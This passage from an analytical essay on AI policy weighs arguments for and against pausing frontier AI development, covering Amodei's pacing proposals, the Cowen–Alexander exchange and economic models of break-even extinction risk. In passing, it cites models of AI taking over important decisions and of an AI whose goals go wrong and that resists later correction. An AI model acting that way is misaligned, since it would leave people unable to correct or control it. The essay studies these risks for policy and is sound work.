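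Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A single company or country can take any of these steps.

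It may not be enough, however. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year's delay is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use the time to set up something more durable. One option they mention is an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also concludes that a democratic alliance cannot govern risks this large alone, and calls for a United Nations process on verification.

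These proposals concede part of Thiel's premise, that lasting control must be international. But a treaty does not require a world government. Inspectors have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, although North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. AI may be harder to police than uranium because, as algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less computing power to train, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. If that continues for decades, a treaty could require the intrusive monitoring that Thiel fears. Supporters of a strict agreement admit that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course opens more.

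The heads of rival companies quickly backed Amodei's call. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as supporters, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautious, and notes that the White House pushed back. The executives' agreement made some observers suspicious. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the companies may be sincere but points out that a slower pace would also help them strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and wants stronger public control, which is the opposite of what Thiel wants.

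Thompson has also objected on grounds of liberty. In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted with some doubts, he wrote that he would rather "roll the dice" than live under a national or global regime that regulates intelligence: "Surviving isn’t everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." This is a value judgement, which no forecast could refute. But everyone would bear the risk, including people who would have preferred the regulation.

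### Cowen's argument from ignorance of the future

Cowen's argument, unlike Thiel's, does not rely on the idea of the Antichrist. He published it on *Marginal Revolution* in March 2023, and The Free Press reprinted it. He wrote that almost all living Americans have known only American dominance of the world and an absence of truly radical technological change. He argued that AI is about to end that technological stability, that war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan may end American dominance, and that people who have lived "outside of history" are badly prepared for these changes.

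Cowen then turned to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Yet nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen these effects, and Cowen thought nobody could foresee those of AI either. So he declined to debate the details of doom scenarios and recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific future is unlikely. He also suspected that the longer people argue about the future, the more they overestimate its dangers, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

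Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that we cannot stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway, and asked, "do we at least get something for our trouble?" He thought AI could bring great benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. If America waited, it might face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation when governments could not even make the United Nations work. He also doubted that a civilization too timid to accept more intelligence would survive for long. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

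The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen, and that would be a reason to worry.

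Alexander tried three ways of making sense of Cowen's reasoning. Cowen might be relying on a track record, since perhaps a hundred major inventions have arrived without killing everyone. But one could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species arose and replaced its predecessor, which gives a rate near 100%. Cowen might instead be treating extinction as one of a hundred equally likely futures, which gives it a 1% chance, but then anyone could halve the risk by thinking of another hundred. Or Cowen might be counting an unproven danger as zero risk, a mistake Alexander says doctors made when they told people there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number.

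Alexander's own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%, is also flawed. That figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities, just like the 1% he had mocked, so ignorance alone doesn't justify either number.

His reply also leaves out Cowen's point that stability is not an option, which doesn't depend on the fallacy. That point is a good answer to anyone who hopes to keep the world of 2023 but a poor argument against slowing AI, because a society can accept that great change is coming and still prefer to meet it a year or two later with better safeguards. Choosing between a fast and a slow path also means comparing their risks, which Cowen says nobody can do. Yet he makes such comparisons himself when he expects the good to "considerably outweigh" the bad and warns of what happens if China gets ahead. The printing press is also a biased example,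 because a civilization destroyed by an invention would have no historians to draw the lesson.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would apply Cowen's agnosticism to almost any earlier technology, but not to AI much more capable than people. Such an AI could act on its own, whereas the printing press multiplied what humans could do. Cowen treats doom as one improbable story among many. Mowshowitz thinks that once humans no longer do the thinking that shapes the world, most possible futures are bad for them, whatever the details. On that view, humans are unlikely to stay in charge. The two therefore disagree about what happens by default, and uncertainty about the details does not settle that disagreement.

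### The investment challenge

By September 2026 Cowen was also challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. He argued that if they really expect disaster, they should be able to say which prices will move.

Yglesias answered that people worried about AI had mostly advised him to buy, and that some of their advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of extinction. An investor can use the first belief to decide what to buy, while the second matters mainly for policy. An investor who wanted to bet against them would have to bet that AI is a bubble. Yglesias did find it "a little embarrassing" that their forecasts are so hard to tell apart from those of AI optimists.

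A bet on extinction can't pay, because nobody would be left to collect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed long-term interest rates as an indirect test of what investors expect from AI. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to, so real interest rates should rise if many investors come to expect either outcome. Rates could therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world, but not whether they expect it to bring disaster or wealth.

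## How much extinction risk would justify a delay

Pausing AI development sacrifices the value of the progress that would otherwise have been made, but it may also lower the chance of extinction. The break-even risk reduction is how far that chance must fall for the benefit to equal the loss. Calculating it starts with a forecast of how much AI will add to economic growth.

### What AI might add to growth

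Thiel and Cowen both expect AI to add fairly little to growth. Thiel's comparison with the internet implies about one extra percentage point a year, and Cowen expects half a point. In a talk reported in Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026), Cowen attributed his low figure to government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which he estimates make up 40% to 50% of the American economy and thinks will be "very slow to adjust". In an interview for Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he cited the period from 1995 to 1998 as a precedent, when basic software and better inventory management raised American productivity by about half a percentage point. He said AI is much better than that software, but people and institutions still have to learn to use it.

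In a 2026 article on AI and growth, Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", compares the economy to a chain with weak links. If machines could do, in unlimited quantity, the tasks that account for a quarter of the economy, output in his simplest model would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − ¼), a gain of one third. It would then stop rising because people would still do everything else at the old pace. Growth speeds up for good only when machines can do nearly everything, and Jones thinks it could then pass 5% a year. That may take decades. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a forecast by Jones and Christopher Tonetti that output will be just 4% higher by 2040. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

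Moll and Imas consider total growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would roughly double incomes. They dispute much higher predictions from people close to the AI industry. Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30% or more. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. But some serious models do produce double-digit growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output grows by 12% a year once machines do 40% of tasks.

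### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Assume that the value of the future is proportional to output, that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and that a one-year delay only postpones the faster growth. An economy that would have moved to 2.5% growth then spends one more year at 2%. Its output in every later year is 1.02/1.025 of what it would have been, or about 0.5% lower.

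If a delay destroys a share *d* of the future's value, and the chance of extinction without the delay is *p*, the delay breaks even when it reduces that chance by (1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*). When *p* and *d* are small, this is close to *d*, so a delay that destroys 0.5% of the future's value must reduce extinction risk by about half a percentage point to break even.

| Growth with AI | Later output lost to a one-year delay | Break-even, if the delay might become permanent |
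|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Cowen) | 0.5% | about 3 points |
| 3% (Thiel's internet comparison) | 1.0% | about 3.5 points |
| 4.5% (Moll and Imas) | 2.4% | about 5 points |
| 10% (the low end of Amodei's range) | 7.3% | about 10 points |

The last column adds a 5% chance that the delay never ends and eliminates half of all future value, which raises the extinction risk needed to justify a delay by 2.5 percentage points. This addition accounts for about five sixths of the total on Cowen's growth forecast and about a quarter at 10% growth. Anyone who shares Thiel's and Cowen's modest expectations of AI therefore has little economic reason to oppose a short pause, unless there is a real danger that it would become permanent. Even then, half of all future value is a large loss to attribute to half a percentage point of growth, since an economy growing at 2% takes about 140 years to become half the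 size of one growing at 2.5%.

World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so losing even half a percent of it would cost more than $550 billion a year. Clancy makes a similar point about the value of small changes in the pace of progress in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*.

Whether a year's delay could be justified depends on how large the risk is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus put the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord puts AI's share at about ten points, and Scott Alexander's figure for extinction from AI was 33%. If a year of extra safety work removed a tenth of the AI risk, it would lower it by 0.3, 1 or 3.3 points. On Cowen's growth forecast, the smallest reduction would not justify even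 a pause that was certain to end. Ord's figure would justify that pause but not one with the 5% chance of becoming permanent, and Alexander's would justify both.

### When people are already rich

Treating value as proportional to output makes delay look worse than it is, because it values a year of life at only what the person consumes, and people pay far more than that to stay alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times average consumption of about $40,000. Extinction would destroy the full $250,000 of value, while a delay would only slightly reduce the $40,000 of consumption.

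If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the loss from a one-year delay falls to at most 0.08% of the future's value on Cowen's forecast, and to about 1.3% at 10% growth. The permanence penalty also shrinks, because the future's value no longer falls in proportion to income.

Jones used these figures to ask how long a society should run a dangerous AI. In his first model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. At today's value of life, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the benefit outweighs the risk. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

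How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a value of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the AI carried a 2% annual risk, they shouldn't switch it on in either case, because the risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the gain would be 10%.

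The difference is so large because at a value of 2 wellbeing has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, a year of life scores 6 today and can never score more than 7, so even infinite wealth would make it only a sixth better. A second model shows the consequences. Here society either accepts a single risk of extinction at the start or never uses the AI, and the table gives the largest risk worth accepting:

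| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. That changes the result because the ceiling limits the benefit of a larger income but not of a longer life. Preventing a death from cancer is the same kind of benefit as preventing one from extinction.

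Cowen's medical forecast supports his case better than his growth forecast does. He told Sana that within about 40 years AI could help cure basically everything that kills people. He also said that these cures would hardly show up in growth rates, because a new treatment has no earlier price to compare it with. If he is right, the main harm from delay is the deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented.

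But someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than never have AI might still prefer to wait a year if that lowered the risk to 27%. Jones's second model leaves out the option of waiting, though he notes that it may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

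Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion than Jones. They assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over the important decisions, since humans would otherwise slow the economy down. Humanity could then die out if the AI's goals were wrong from the start, or went wrong later and nobody could correct them. If wellbeing has a ceiling, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to remove this risk, and might refuse to build the AI if some of it remained. Without a ceiling, enormous wealth can outweigh the danger, as it does for Jones.

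They also show what total uncertainty might imply. In their account, doom depends on whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong, and whether it resists later correction. Giving each a 50% chance produces a 19% chance of doom. They call this position "radical agnosticism", the phrase Cowen used to argue for going ahead. The 19% is no more solid than Alexander's 50%, for the same reason. A larger weakness is that their welfare formula includes consumption and humanity's survival but omits longer individual lives, the benefit that made a large difference in Jones's model.

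### Could faster growth make extinction less likely?

All of these calculations assume that faster progress is less safe. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell challenge that assumption in "Existential Risk and Growth", which Aschenbrenner first drafted alone in 2020. In their model, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises as technology advances but falls when society gives up consumption to reduce it.

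Faster growth then shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people rich enough to care less about further consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. For example, a society that spends 50 years in a stage with a 0.2% annual risk faces a total risk of nearly 10%. Getting through the stage in 25 years cuts that to about 5%, as long as the extra speed doesn't raise the annual risk.

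This result is the best formal support for Thiel and Cowen, because it would justify speed even if preventing extinction were the only goal. It fits nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, the dangers in MacAskill's plateau argument, but fits AI less well if the main danger is the first launch of a system that nobody can control. Hurrying towards that launch does not make it safer and leaves less time to prepare.

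The result also requires governments to spend as much on safety as is in their citizens' interests. As Growiec and Prettner describe the model, humanity avoids extinction only if the share of output it gives up for safety approaches 100% fast enough. A very rich society might manage that and still live well on what is left, but companies racing one another have a strong incentive to spend less.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a simple model by Binder that combines the danger from AI with other dangers to humanity. In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of killing humanity each year, even slow safety research would justify waiting. The opposite would hold if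 a pandemic that only AI could stop were likely in the next decade.

### Future people and people now alive

Bostrom has made strong arguments both for haste and for accepting delay. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around ours wastes the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up at most about 1% of the time available. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

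A year's delay loses so little here because humanity still reaches the same level of development, only later, whereas in the worked example the delayed economy never catches up. That can't stay true forever if growth has a limit. Cowen expects civilization to last for centuries, so he would reject the assumption of billions of years. But even if humanity had only 1,000 good years ahead, the same reasoning would justify up to ten years of delay to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. That is far longer than the pauses now under discussion, though the argument doesn't support a permanent one.

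Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive, which greatly changes how much risk seems acceptable. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

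Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and often zero when the risk is already low. An early launch is favoured if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Longer waits make sense if the research moves at a moderate speed, or if other medical advances greatly reduce deaths from ageing.

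However, Bostrom's method overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause. To match an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5% of everyone alive, dies each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk at launch is 20%, a one-year delay would have to cut it by about two percentage points to be justified on his assumption, but by only about 0.6 points at the actual death rate.

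Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he would often have developers finish it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Amodei similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Bostrom's advice assumes that developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

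The result depends on ignoring future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. One defence of it in the comments was that voters and governments already care little about people who have not been conceived. That is true, but the question is what they ought to do.

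Cowen in particular can't use this argument, because he gives future people nearly the same weight as people today. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, more than 100 billion people will be born in the next 1,000 years, over a dozen for every person now alive. The 2026 paper fits Thiel's argument better, since that has always been about what stagnation does to people alive today.
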